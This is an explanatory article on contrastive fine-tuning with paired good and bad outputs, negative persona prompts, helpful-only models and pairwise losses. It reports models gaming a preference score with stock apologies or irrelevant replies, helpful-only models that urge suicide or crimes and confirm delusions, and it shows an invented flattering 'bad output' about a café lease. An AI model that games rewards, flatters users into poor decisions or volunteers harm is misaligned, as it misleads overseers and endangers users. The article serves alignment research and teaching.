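# Contrastive fine-tuning of language models with good and bad outputs, and the use of negative persona models

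## What contrastive fine-tuning is and why it needs bad examples

Contrastive fine-tuning adjusts a language model after its main training, using pairs of good and bad answers to the same request. Developers change the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that the good answer becomes more probable relative to the bad one. They use the method to make chat assistants safer and more helpful, and to give an assistant a particular character. It requires a supply of bad answers, which well-meaning people and well-behaved models seldom write. Some developers therefore get them from a negative persona model, which is a model instructed to behave badly, for example by flattering, sneering or inventing facts.

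### The probability of an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. A chat works the same way. Calvin University's course notes *376 Unit 1* describe a conversation as a document with markers showing whose turn it is, which the model continues one token at a time.

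Tuan and Wang (2024), in *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples*, write the probability of a whole answer as the product of its token probabilities, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. If a model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 in this way, the answer has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01. A user who sent the same prompt a hundred times would get exactly this answer about once.

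This product shrinks quickly as answers get longer. An answer of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability below one in 10^60. Researchers therefore use its natural logarithm, called the log probability, which turns the product into a sum. For the three tokens above, it is −0.69 − 1.61 − 2.30, or about −4.6. Values nearer zero mean a more probable answer. The sum includes only the tokens of the answer, not those of the prompt. For example, *Q-Reflector* (2026), a paper on models that judge whether an action on a computer screen worked, adds up the log probabilities of every token in the response, including the marker that ends it.

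The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to one, so raising the probability of one answer lowers the combined probability of the others. When training makes an answer less likely, other answers become more likely, but not necessarily ones the developer wants. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) uses this constraint to track where probability goes during training.

### What supervised fine-tuning leaves undone

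The usual first step after the main training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes how developers collect instructions with answers worth imitating and continue the same next-token training on those examples. Training minimizes a loss, which falls as the log probability of the given answer rises. The loss has no term for any other answer. Some other answers must lose probability, but the loss does not determine which ones, and those closest to the good answer (same topic, same format, one wrong claim) may well gain probability too.

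In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small open model, on only the preferred answers from HH-RLHF, a public collection of answer pairs from the AI company Anthropic. The log probability of the rejected answers rose along with that of the preferred ones, and sometimes ended up higher. This was a pilot on one small model, but the loss doesn't penalize rejected answers at any model size.

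A second experiment, in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (Hamdan and Yuret, 2025), measured how much bad answers could add. It used grade-school science questions, such as which of four substances is a compound, where "table salt" is right and "salt water" is a tempting mistake. Fine-tuning the model Mistral-7B on 6,615 questions with their correct answers raised its accuracy from 60% to 66%. This made the correct answers more probable but hardly reduced the probability of the plausible wrong ones. Hamdan and Yuret then trained a second copy of the model on wrong answers only, and scored each option by its log probability under the first copy minus its log probability under the second. Accuracy rose to 81%. Most of the gain came early, when increasing the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 percentage points.

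A few dozen wrong answers cannot have taught the model much science. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model already had the knowledge, but the probability it gave to other plausible options hid it. Their method compares two models on multiple-choice questions and cannot easily be used to generate text, so it does not establish that a single model trained on pairs of good and bad answers would improve as much. It does show that wrong answers contain information that thousands of right answers did not provide.

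Bad examples also do not replace good ones. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a case study of Hausa, compared SFT alone with SFT followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), the most widely used loss for pairs. After SFT alone, 32% or 45% of responses to harmful prompts were medium- or high-quality refusals, depending on the training data. Adding DPO cut wrongful refusals of harmless prompts to 11%, and the model still refused every harmful prompt, but 94–95% of its refusals were now low-quality. The pairwise loss rewarded the model for making a refusal more probable than compliance and gave no extra reward for fluent Hausa.

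### The pair and the margin

*LLM Persona Unlearning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives two answers from the same Llama model to a homeowner who plans to sell without an estate agent to save the commission. The homeowner says a neighbour claimed that the paperwork is easy and buyers are honest, and asks for confirmation that there is no risk. The good answer advises caution, explains the risks in pricing, contracts and buyers, and suggests paying a lawyer to review the documents. The bad answer calls the plan excellent, agrees with the neighbour on every point and tells the owner to go for it. The request, the good output and the bad output make a pair. Many papers call the good output chosen or preferred, and the bad output rejected or dispreferred.

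The margin is the log probability of the good output minus that of the bad output. Suppose the model initially assigns log probabilities of −300 to the cautious answer, which is the good output, and −180 to the flattering one. The margin is then −120. Much of this gap may reflect length rather than a strong preference for flattery, since the cautious answer is several times longer and every extra token lowers its total log probability.

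To separate the effect of training from this starting point, developers keep a reference model, which is a frozen copy from before the contrastive training. If training moves the good answer to −290 and the bad one to −200, the margin becomes −90. That is an improvement of 30 over the reference, with 10 from the good answer rising and 20 from the bad one falling. The improvement would also be 30 if the good answer moved to −310 and the bad one to −220, even though the good answer would then be less probable than it was at the start.

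### Personas, and three things to keep apart

Li and colleagues obtained both answers about the house by keeping the homeowner's question the same and changing the system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation to tell the assistant how to behave. The two versions instructed the assistant either to agree unconditionally with the user or to be candid and supportive. This works because the system prompt is part of the document that the model continues, so a different opening makes a different speaker likely.

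A persona is a consistent way of answering that carries over from one question to the next. A flattering assistant, for example, will praise both a reckless mortgage and a reckless house sale. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes an explanation of where personas come from. A model trained to predict an enormous range of text has to predict what many kinds of people and characters would say, so it learns to simulate them. Later training refines one character, the Assistant, which is the one users mostly interact with. The Assistant is distinct from the model, as a character is distinct from its author. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this explanation is, but making bad examples requires only that a prompt can still bring out other characters.

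A negative persona is a flawed way of answering, such as cruel, flattering or careless. The term can also refer to the instruction, the model or the text used to produce bad examples. The instruction, or negative prompt, is a few sentences asking for the flaw. The negative persona model is whatever model answers under that instruction, often the same model that developers are about to train, with its weights unchanged. The text it writes becomes the bad output in the pair. Training then contrasts that text with the good output under the plain prompt, which is the homeowner's question without the instruction.

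A model told to show a bad trait can fail to show it clearly. Li and colleagues used a judge model (a language model that scores outputs) to grade how strongly answers showed the requested persona, from 0 to 4. Three unmodified models averaged between 3.86 and 3.99 when told to flatter, but only 2.35 to 3.14 when told to be apathetic. In one of the apathetic examples, a tenant is locked out with daily medication inside the flat, and the model gives brief and fairly sensible advice to ring the landlord and check the lease. A developer who labelled that answer "bad" because the model had been told to be apathetic would mostly be teaching the model to write longer answers.

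The text is also poor evidence of how the model usually behaves. A model may flatter heavily on request but almost never by default, so a set of flattering answers doesn't show how often the model would flatter unasked.

### Why bad answers are scarce

Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022) observed in *The Cringe Loss* that standard training treats everything people have written as an example to follow. Negative examples, or replies that a model should not give to a certain prompt, had to be gathered separately, from crowdworkers who wrote or labelled toxic and contradictory replies or from users of a public chatbot who clicked a thumbs-down button.

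Preference datasets such as HH-RLHF contain a rejected answer for every prompt, but the rejected answer is often only slightly worse than the preferred one. In an example that Jurafsky and Martin adapt from HH-RLHF, the user asks whether garlic helps with colds. The preferred answer is that it can, though it causes bad breath, and the rejected answer is that it probably would. In *Negative-Prompt-driven Alignment for Generative Language Model*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2024) scored the whole dataset with a reward model, which rates answers roughly as people would. Only about 25% of pairs differed by more than one point, and fewer than 0.5% by more than five. For scale, two harmless lists of vampire films in the same paper differ by about 1.6 points.

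Developers now commonly get pairs by sampling from the model itself. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from a Japanese model project, describes sampling four answers to each prompt, scoring them with a judge model, and using the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest as rejected. This method catches faults the model actually has. But if the model has already had safety training, all four answers to an everyday question will probably be decent, and the dullest will score lowest. Cruelty or flattery that appears once in ten thousand answers will almost never be among the four.

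A negative prompt avoids the wait for bad outputs. Qiao and colleagues told the model to act as a harmful chatbot that gives deliberately misleading replies, and used a matching positive prompt to get the good outputs. An earlier method, RLCD, put contrasting prefixes before the request, according to *PopAlign* (2024). A prompt can also produce only the good side of a pair. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared refusals written by people with refusals its own model gave under a system prompt, and adopted the model's refusals as the chosen answers for safety training.

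Generating bad answers with instructions is appealing mostly because it takes little work. Li and colleagues wrote no answers by hand, but applied five pairs of instructions to 150 questions to get 750 candidate pairs for each persona and model. They knew in advance which answer in each pair was meant to be bad. Some flaws are harder to elicit than others, and for the evil persona they sometimes had to adapt the prompts and add new ones to get enough usable pairs. The bad answers may also be too exaggerated to teach the model much. Hamdan and Yuret found that plausible wrong answers taught their model more than irrelevant ones did, and an assistant that praises a house sale in capital letters is making an obvious mistake.

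### A different thing with a similar name

In much of machine learning, "contrastive learning" means training a model to represent items as vectors (embeddings) so that similar items lie close together and dissimilar ones far apart. A search engine can then find related documents by comparing their vectors. Tuan and Wang distinguish this from training that rewards good answers and penalises bad ones, which changes the probabilities of the answers themselves according to whether they are right for their prompt. The two answers about the house sale share a subject and much of their vocabulary, so their vectors could be very similar even though one is the good answer in the pair and the other is the bad one.

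### The order of the work

Developers start with a set of ordinary requests like the homeowner's, a negative prompt describing the flaw, and usually a positive prompt describing its opposite. They then generate a good and a bad answer to each request. They keep the pairs in which the bad answer shows the intended flaw, the good one does not, and the two do not differ mainly in something irrelevant such as length. Next, they train the model with a loss that widens the margin between the good and bad answers. Finally, they test the model on requests it was not trained on. Li and colleagues set aside 50 of their 200 questions for this test, along with newly worded instructions, because a model can stop producing the particular bad answers it saw in training but still flatter in other words.

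## Writing the prompts and generating good and bad outputs

A developer training against a flaw needs pairs of answers that differ in that flaw and little else. *RLCD* (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation; Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) sets out the basic method. It uses the prompt that produced each answer as the answer's label, so nobody has to read two answers and choose between them.

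### Labels from prompts

The established alternative at the time was AI feedback, in which a language model wrote two answers to the same prompt and a model (often the same one) picked the better one. Two answers to one prompt tend to be similar, which makes the choice close to arbitrary. In one conversation, a user wanted to spread a damaging claim about someone, and both answers from LLaMA-7B, a small open model from Meta, complied. The model still gave the second answer a 58% chance of being better, and its probabilities for most pairs were even closer to 50%.

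RLCD starts from a base model, which has learned to continue text but not to act as an assistant, and from a set of conversations that stop where the assistant should reply. Yang and colleagues made two versions of each conversation, one hinting at the wanted trait and the other at its opposite. The model answered each version once. The answer to the positive prompt automatically became the good output, and the answer to the negative prompt the bad one. For the damaging claim, the positive prompt produced a warning about the consequences for the other person's life, and the negative prompt produced cheerful encouragement.

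Yang and colleagues then trained a preference model, a copy of the base model that scores answers, to score each good output above its bad partner. Finally, they trained the base model on further prompts with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that made high-scoring answers more probable and penalised the model for moving too far from the original base model. Developers can now skip both steps and train the model directly on the pairs with a pairwise loss such as DPO.

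### Writing the two prompts

Yang and colleagues gave two rules. The positive prompt should be more likely than the negative one to elicit the desired trait, and the two prompts should otherwise be as alike as possible. The second rule matters because training cannot separate the trait from anything else that varies with it. If the positive prompt for kindness is long and formal while the negative one is short and slangy, the good answers will probably be longer and more formal too, and the model will learn length and formality along with kindness. They found that the second rule often deserved more effort than the first, since even a slight hint was enough to make the answers differ.

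Yang and colleagues followed both rules with a small change to the prompt. A base model sees a conversation as a transcript in which each assistant turn begins with "Assistant" and a colon, and they put a short description in parentheses between the two. For the helpfulness task, the description was "giving a helpful response" in one prompt and "giving an unhelpful response" in the other, a difference of three letters. For harmlessness, they wrote sixteen pairs of descriptions and drew one pair at random each time. One pair was "simulating a very kind person" and "simulating a really evil person", the second of which specifies a negative persona. If the conversation contained earlier assistant turns, they attached the opposite description to those turns to sharpen the contrast with the new one.

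The descriptions in the prompts also gave the model unwanted hints. Yang and colleagues had to remove many mentions of politeness because the trained model quickly learned to raise its score by opening with "Thank you" or "Sorry". In a side experiment where the descriptions mentioned only harmlessness, the trained model often gave replies unrelated to the conversation, since a meaningless reply is harmless. Developers never think to mention most of the qualities of a good answer, and a prompt that names only one can lose the others.

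Chat models accept longer instructions, usually in the system prompt, and these leave more room for accidental differences. Li and colleagues controlled these differences with persona cards. Each card describes the flaw, its desirable counterpart, and what counts as neither, such as being wordy, being direct, or merely discussing bad conduct. The choice of counterpart also needs care. Li and colleagues paired the flattering persona with an honest and supportive one, and the hallucinating persona with one that admits uncertainty. If they had paired flattery with bluntness, the model would have learned to be curt from the good outputs.

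The requests matter as much as the instructions, because some requests give a persona no chance to show its flaw. For example, a question about capital cities gives a flattering persona nothing to praise. Li and colleagues had a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, write everyday and technical questions for each persona, and each question had to invite the flaw without naming it. The same model wrote several differently worded pairs of instructions, which reduces the risk that all the bad outputs share the quirks of a single phrasing.

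### How well prompt labels worked in 2023

Yang and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B for three tasks, each with about 40,000 prompts: replying harmlessly in conversations full of offensive text, giving helpful answers, and writing story outlines. They generated the pairs once with LLaMA-7B itself and once with the larger LLaMA-30B. For each rival method, people then compared 200 pairs of final answers, and GPT-4 compared 1,000.

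A relabelling test kept the RLCD answers but used the model that wrote them to label which of the two was better. This separates the benefit of labelling answers by their prompts from the benefit of generating them with contrasting prompts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model trained with RLCD's prompt labels.

| Quality judged | Against AI feedback, 7B data | Against AI feedback, 30B data | Against relabelled pairs, 7B data | Against relabelled pairs, 30B data |
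|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 84.8 | 60.3 | 86.0 | 54.6 |
| Helpfulness in the same offensive conversations | 71.0 | 55.3 | 75.8 | 53.2 |
| Helpfulness in ordinary conversations | 85.4 | 47.8 | 86.3 | 47.3 |
| Story outlines | 78.5 | 35.9 | 88.8 | 36.4 |

The prompt labels won every comparison by a wide margin with data from the 7B model. With data from the 30B model, their lead over AI feedback on harmlessness narrowed to 60.3 against 39.7, and AI feedback won on ordinary helpfulness and outlines. The relabelling test showed the same pattern. Human graders rated RLCD more favourably than GPT-4 did, and at 30B they rated it equal to AI feedback or slightly better on every task.

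The preference models themselves were poor. Yang and colleagues tested them on 2,000 human-labelled pairs. On harmlessness, the one trained on RLCD pairs from the 7B model agreed with the human labels 52.4% of the time, barely above chance, and the one trained on AI feedback agreed 35.6% of the time. With data from the 30B model, the figures were 55.9% and 45.7%. Yang and colleagues suggest that a small model asked which answer is "less harmful" may favour the harmful one because the word "harmful" appears in the question. The low score for RLCD may partly reflect the test, since the two answers in a human-labelled pair are often very similar, and a model trained on strong contrasts has seen few such pairs.

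RLCD labelled each output according to the prompt that produced it, so some of the labels were wrong. When a user wanted to vandalise a mailbox, the 7B model answered the positive prompt with jokey instructions, while the 30B model answered the negative prompt by scolding the user for being unethical. In a conversation about body weight, the 30B model's answer to the negative prompt was more sympathetic than its answer to the positive one.

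Yang and colleagues also trained a model with supervised fine-tuning on RLCD's good outputs alone, which gives some evidence on whether the bad outputs were needed. At 7B, GPT-4 preferred RLCD to this model by 69.7 to 30.3 on harmlessness and by 89.5 to 10.5 on helpfulness. The bad outputs probably account for part of the gap, but the two models were also trained with different methods, so the comparison doesn't show how much.

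LLaMA-7B could write a contrasting pair of answers more reliably than it could tell which was better. At 30B, most of that advantage had gone, and current judge models are far more capable than LLaMA-30B. A prompt is therefore probably no longer the best available label, though this extrapolates from two sizes of one old model. Negative prompts are still useful because they produce flaws that ordinary sampling almost never would. Li and colleagues use instructions to generate the answers, then have a judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, check both answers in each pair. They keep a pair only if the judge finds that each answer shows the persona its prompt asked for and has relevant, intelligible content.

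### Scoring a pair with the prompts that made it

A judge is a second model to run and trust. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, obtained a score from the generating model alone. Their method, DLMA, makes pairs as RLCD does and then computes the log probability of each answer twice, once under the positive prompt and once under the negative one. The score of the pair is:

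(log probability of the good output under the positive prompt − its log probability under the negative prompt) − (log probability of the bad output under the positive prompt − its log probability under the negative prompt)

Suppose the good output has a log probability of −200 under the positive prompt and −215 under the negative one, a difference of 15. The bad output has −190 under the positive prompt and −180 under the negative one, a difference of −10. The pair's score is 15 − (−10) = 25. If the negative prompt had failed and produced an ordinary answer, that answer would be about as probable under either prompt, so its difference would be near zero and the score would fall to about 15. Comparing the same answer under both prompts also removes much of the usual penalty for length, although a long answer has more tokens over which a difference can build up.

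Liu and colleagues checked the scores against GPT-4's judgments of the same pairs. GPT-4 preferred the positive prompt's answer in 35% of pairs that scored between 0 and 10, and in 80% of those that scored above 30. If any score above zero counts as a preference for the good output, Llama2-7B agreed with GPT-4 on 77.4% of pairs. When asked directly which answer was better, the same model agreed on 55.5%. Its probabilities evidently contained knowledge that the direct question did not bring out.

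The score works only on text that the model has written itself. On the existing answers in PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, its agreement with GPT-4 fell to 53.8%. The score also measures how well an answer fits one instruction and not the other, so if the negative prompt brings out bad spelling along with cruelty, misspelt answers will score as strong examples of bad output.

Liu and colleagues trained with a version of DPO that requires a wider margin for pairs with a higher score. In GPT-4's comparisons on the safety dataset, their 7B model won 43% of the time against one trained with RLCD, lost 25%, and tied the rest. Most of the benefit came from the contrasting prompts, and the scores added a smaller improvement. The full method won 30% and lost 17% against a version trained without the scores, and won 53% and lost 24% against a version that generated both answers from the same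 prompt.

### Reversing the preference with the system prompt

RLCD and DLMA treat one answer as good and the other as bad in all circumstances. *Configurable Safety Tuning of Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (Gallego, 2024) makes the label depend on the system prompt. Gallego had the model answer risky requests, then criticise each answer and rewrite it safely. He used each pair of answers twice, which doubled the training data without generating new answers. The safe rewrite was preferred when the system prompt asked for a harmless assistant, and the original answer was preferred when it described an uncensored one.

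Gallego compared Configurable Safety Tuning with ordinary DPO, which was trained on the same pairs using only the harmless system prompt. He tested each model under both the harmless and uncensored prompts, and GPT-4 judged whether each answer matched the prompt the model was given. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, an open model, initially scored 0.73 under the harmless prompt and 0.85 under the uncensored one. Ordinary DPO raised the first score to 0.96 but cut the second to 0.12, while Configurable Safety Tuning raised both to 1.00. On SOLAR-Instruct, DPO scored 1.00 under the harmless prompt and 0.00 under the uncensored one, and Configurable Safety Tuning scored 1.00 and 0.96.

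The fall to 0.12 shows that Gallego's DPO model, though trained under only one system prompt, also changed its behaviour under the opposite one. Gallego wanted companies to be able to choose their own safety settings, so for him this was a defect. A developer training against a negative persona to remove a flaw would welcome the effect, and would have no reason to use the reversed pairs, which teach the model to keep showing the flaw when prompted to.

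*Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data* (2025) extends the idea from two settings to a scale. A stronger teacher model writes answers aimed at different scores on a written rubric, such as one for formality or adherence to a persona. It also condenses the rubric and target score into a system prompt of two or three sentences. Each pair of answers again appears twice, with the preference reversed the second time. Target scores could also help with negative personas, because a developer could ask for a mildly flattering answer as well as a grovelling one.

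### Other sources of bad outputs

The same model under a negative prompt is a useful source of bad outputs because its good and bad answers share vocabulary, formatting and knowledge, so they should differ mostly in the trait. On-policy text is text sampled from the model being trained. The bad answers are only partly on-policy, because they come from that model's weights but under a negative prompt, and the model might hardly ever write them under the plain prompt.

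A weaker model can supply bad outputs without a persona. Its answers are less fluent, less knowledgeable and less attentive to the request, and they often differ in length. This may be acceptable when the aim is general quality, but it is a poor way to train a particular trait. If the aim is to reduce flattery, for example, the trained model can learn to favour the stronger model's style without learning anything about flattery. Taking the bad outputs from a different model of any strength causes some of the same problem, because each model has its own phrasing.

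Developers can also make bad outputs by spoiling good ones. *Sequence-level Large Language Model Training with Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Feng, Rawal and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of doing this that take little compute: replacing 15% of the tokens with others that were plausible under the model, cutting the answer off at a random point, and attaching the answer to a different question. It compared these with the model's own samples and with answers from GPT-3.5 that were unhelpful by request. The good outputs were human-written answers to instructions, and the evaluation measured how often GPT-3.5 rated each trained model's answer above the human one.

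For OpenLlama-3B, supervised fine-tuning alone gave a win rate of 52.2%. Training against the unhelpful GPT-3.5 answers raised it to 55.5%, against a ranked mixture of spoiled answers to 60.8%, and against the model's own samples, ranked by similarity to the human answer, to 64.3%. Feng and colleagues conclude that an irrelevant or unhelpful answer carries little information, whereas a toxic one shows clearly what to avoid. Their comparison is weaker than it looks because the GPT-3.5 condition had one bad output per prompt and the others had eleven. Without the ranking, the model's own samples reached only 56%, almost the same as the GPT-3.5 answers. On the older GPT2-XL, though, training against the GPT-3.5 answers lowered the win rate from 47.1% with supervised fine-tuning to 38.3%.

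Training against good answers that have been damaged at random teaches a model to finish its sentences and stay on the subject, but the damaged answers don't represent a persona. For character work, it would be more useful to have a model rewrite the good answer to be flattering while keeping its facts, order and length. Gallego did the reverse by rewriting an unsafe answer into a safe one. In both cases the two answers share much of their wording, and some loss functions work badly on such pairs.

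The model's ordinary answer can also serve as the bad output if the developer wants to change the default behaviour. It is fully on-policy and needs only normal sampling. Open Character Training, a method for giving assistants a chosen character, uses ordinary answers this way, so "bad" means only that the answer lacks the new character. If the ordinary answer is accurate and kind, training will push the model away from some of that accuracy and kindness unless the good output has them too.

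### Refusal and caricature

A negative prompt works only if the model plays the part, and models with safety training often won't. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemma-3-27B a description of a man who enjoys cruelty for its own sake. When asked what makes a meaningful life, the model replied that it was a harmless AI assistant, declined the role and recommended empathy and growth. With only the persona prompt, it complied with none of the harmful requests in their test.

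The prompt still had some effect. On questions about itself, where there was nothing to refuse, the model averaged 3.14 on a judge's scale of evilness, while the ordinary assistant averaged about 1. The prompt also changed which task the model chose when offered two. A developer who looked only at the milder questions could conclude that the persona worked and then collect a dataset full of refusals.

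A dataset whose bad outputs include refusals to adopt the bad persona would do harm. Suppose the bad output for a question about caring for an elderly parent reads "I can't take on a cruel persona." Training would make the model less likely to decline to be cruel, which is nearly the opposite of the aim, and the example would contain no cruelty for the model to learn to avoid. For a dangerous request, the positive and negative prompts may both produce refusals, and training would then favor one polite refusal over another based on a meaningless label.

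Other models accept the role and overact. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 800 fictional characters, split equally into four groups ranging from moral paragons to villains. Each model received a character description and a scene, and had to continue the scene in character. A judge model deducted points for every departure from the description. Average scores across the models were 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The largest drop was between flawed but good characters and egoists. Letting models reason before they answered did not help.

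One scene had two scheming rulers testing each other. GLM-4.6, a Chinese open model that scored best on villains, wrote calculated smiles and veiled provocations. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with insults and threats of violence, and the judge deducted twice as many points. Models lost the most points on villains who were hypocritical, deceitful or selfish. Yi and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which teaches models to avoid these traits. That is plausible, but they did not compare any model before and after its safety training. Qwen3-max came last on villains, below every Claude model in the test, so a strong reputation for safety does not explain the whole ranking. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may play villains better.

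Caricatured bad outputs damage a dataset. For example, if a developer asks for manipulation and gets open aggression, every bad output contains insults, and the model learns to avoid insults, which it hardly ever used anyway. It remains just as likely to give a subtly manipulative answer that isolates a lonely user from their friends. The judge may well pass these pairs, because open aggression does look evil. The instruction has to describe the conduct the developer is worried about, such as leaving out a risk or praising a weak plan, and the judge needs a description of the subtle form as well.

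Flattering outputs are easier to generate than malicious ones. Unmodified models flatter almost perfectly on request, as the first section described. For the evil persona, Li and colleagues added prompts whenever the first ones yielded too few usable pairs.

### Models trained without refusals

Some laboratories keep helpful-only models, which comply with every request, even harmful ones. Laboratories use these models to measure dangerous abilities, since an ordinary model would refuse to answer the test questions. The training of helpful-only models often changes more than their refusals, so they may be less suited to playing a negative persona than they seem.

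*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a helpful-only version of GPT-4o that OpenAI used for internal evaluations. The model recommended suicide to users who had not raised the subject. The paper treats this as a probable side effect of the helpful-only training. Further training on harmless human-written data made the behavior worse.

By 2026, researchers had found more side effects. Jinx-32B, a helpful-only version of the Chinese model Qwen3-32B, sometimes suggests criminal or dangerous acts to users who didn't ask for them. Many helpful-only models confirm users' delusions instead of questioning them. Most still help with harmful requests even when the system prompt tells them to refuse. Helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, still refuses some requests. Both it and Jinx often express regret for a harmful answer when the user asks about it afterwards. Many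 of these models are also colder. When a bereaved user asks a practical question, an ordinary model would offer sympathy, but these models tend to answer without mentioning the loss.

Simple compliance training produces many of the same faults in other models, while fine-tuning on a similar amount of harmless data does not produce the worst of them. Training a helpful-only model on a written description of its intended character removes much of the problem, though these models still tend to confirm delusions.

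Each side effect of using a helpful-only model to write the bad outputs is an extra difference between them and the good outputs. A developer might want careless answers and get answers that are careless, cold and credulous. Pairing these with warm, careful answers from an ordinary model would teach the fine-tuned model warmth as much as care. A helpful-only model is easiest to justify for severe flaws that an ordinary model will not portray. Even then, the developer has to check its answers for faults nobody requested.

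### One pair in full

The example below is invented. The flaw is flattery, and the two instructions differ only in the words that concern it.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | My café has been busy for its first three weeks, so I want to sign a five-year lease on a second shop. I think the numbers speak for themselves. Do you agree? |
| Positive instruction | You give candid advice. Judge the user's plan on its merits, and say so if you disagree. Write one friendly paragraph of about 75 words. |
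| Negative instruction | You give agreeable advice. Support the user's plan whatever its merits, and never say that you disagree. Write one friendly paragraph of about 75 words. |
| Good output | Three busy weeks are a good start, but I don't think they justify a five-year lease yet. New cafés often draw curious visitors who don't come back, and you haven't seen a quiet season. I'd wait until you have six months of accounts, then check whether the first shop makes a profit after paying you a wage. If the second site can't wait, ask the landlord for a break clause after one year. |
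| Bad output | Three busy weeks are a good start, and I think they justify a five-year lease. You have clearly found what people in the area want, and a second shop would let you build on that while the first is still new. I'd sign soon, since good sites don't stay empty for long. A five-year term also gives you a settled rent, so you can concentrate on the menu and leave the accounts for later. |

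The answers are nearly the same length and have the same tone and opening. The bad one contains no words in all capitals or exclamation marks and never calls the owner a genius. To tell that it is bad, a reader has to notice that it endorses a poor decision. Before training, the developer removes both instructions, so the training data contains only the owner's message and the two answers.

The first check is whether the bad output answers the prompt at all. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) includes a judge prompt that can serve as a template. The judge scores each answer from 0 to 100, where 0 is a complete refusal or deflection, 50 is a heavily hedged answer and 100 is a direct one, and is told to ignore whether the answer is correct or ethical. It is sensible to score this separately from quality, because a judge that rates everything at once may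 give a refusal and a cruel answer the same low score. If the café owner's "bad" answer read "I'd rather not simply agree with you", it would fail this check.

The next check is whether each answer follows its instruction. The pair fails if the bad output includes sensible advice, such as telling the owner to see an accountant before signing. It also fails if the good output praises the plan and mentions the risk only at the end, or if it is honest but contemptuous. An answer that refers to its hidden instruction, with a phrase such as "since you want agreeable advice", should also be discarded, because the user never said that.

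It is harder to check for differences unrelated to flattery. A program can compare lengths and formatting, and reject a pair if one answer is, say, a fifth longer than the other or the only one with bullet points. The exact length limit is a matter of judgement. A judge model is needed to find flaws other than flattery. If the bad output claimed that tenants can cancel any lease within a year, the pair would also train the model on factual accuracy. The bad output in the table has such a flaw, since its closing suggestion to leave the accounts for later is careless advice as well as flattery. A strict developer would delete the suggestion or generate the answer again.

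Some questions yield a usable pair under every instruction and others under only one, so keeping every accepted pair would give the easy questions too much weight. To balance the set, Li and colleagues took accepted pairs from each question in turn until they had 400.

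## Choosing a loss that raises the good output and lowers the bad one

Once the pairs are ready, the developer chooses a loss, the formula whose value training reduces. At each step, an optimiser computes the gradient of the loss, which is how much a slight change in each of the model's weights would change the loss. It then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and the learning rate sets the size of the adjustment. All the losses for pairs raise the probability of the good output relative to the bad one, but they differ in how strongly they change each probability and in what makes them stop.

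Let G and B be the log probabilities of the good and bad outputs under the model being trained, and G₀ and B₀ their log probabilities under the reference model. Most of the formulas also use the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises from near 0 for large negative z to near 1 for large positive z, and equals 0.5 when z is zero.

### Losses before DPO

Unlikelihood training dates from 2019, when Welleck and colleagues used it to stop models from repeating themselves. It keeps the SFT loss for good outputs and adds a penalty for every token of a bad output. For a bad token with probability p, Adolphs and colleagues give the penalty as:

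−α log(1 − p)

Here α is the weight the developer gives the bad outputs. A language model gives each possible next token a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. When α is 1, the penalty lowers the bad token's score with a gradient of size p, the token's probability. The gradient is therefore 0.9 for a bad token with a probability of 90%, and 0.01 for one that has fallen to 1%.

A more obvious penalty would be log p, the log probability of the bad output, but it has no lower bound. Halving p lowers log p by 0.69 whether p falls from a half to a quarter or from one in a billion to one in two billion, so the loss can keep falling long after the model has stopped producing the bad output. The gradient on the token's logit is 1 − p, which approaches its maximum of 1 as p approaches zero. Because the same weights produce all of the model's text, these continued updates eventually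 damage the rest of its output.

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained a model to summarise Reddit posts by raising the log probability of the preferred summary and lowering that of the other one. For a post about a woman who hadn't answered her texts, the trained model wrote "girl" and then repeated "when" until it ran out of space. They call this baseline "unlikelihood", but it minimises log p directly, so its penalty doesn't fade as p falls, whereas the penalty in the 2019 loss does.

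The 2019 loss has its own problem when the two outputs share wording. Both answers to the café owner begin "Three busy weeks are a good start". For each token in that opening, the SFT loss raises the score with strength 1 − p and the penalty lowers it with strength αp, where p is the token's probability. The two balance when p = 1/(1 + α). If α is 1, training pulls every shared token towards a probability of 50%, even those that should be almost certain. Tuan and Wang derive a similar threshold for shared tokens and cite these strong downward pushes as one reason unlikelihood training easily breaks a model's language. They recommend unlikelihood training when lowering the bad output matters nearly as much as raising the good one and the two share little wording.

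The CRINGE loss (2022), by Adolphs and colleagues, compares each bad token with an alternative. The method looks at the model's most probable next tokens, leaves out the bad one, and samples a replacement from the rest. If the bad token has score s and the replacement has score s′, the loss for that token is:

log(1 + e^(s − s′))

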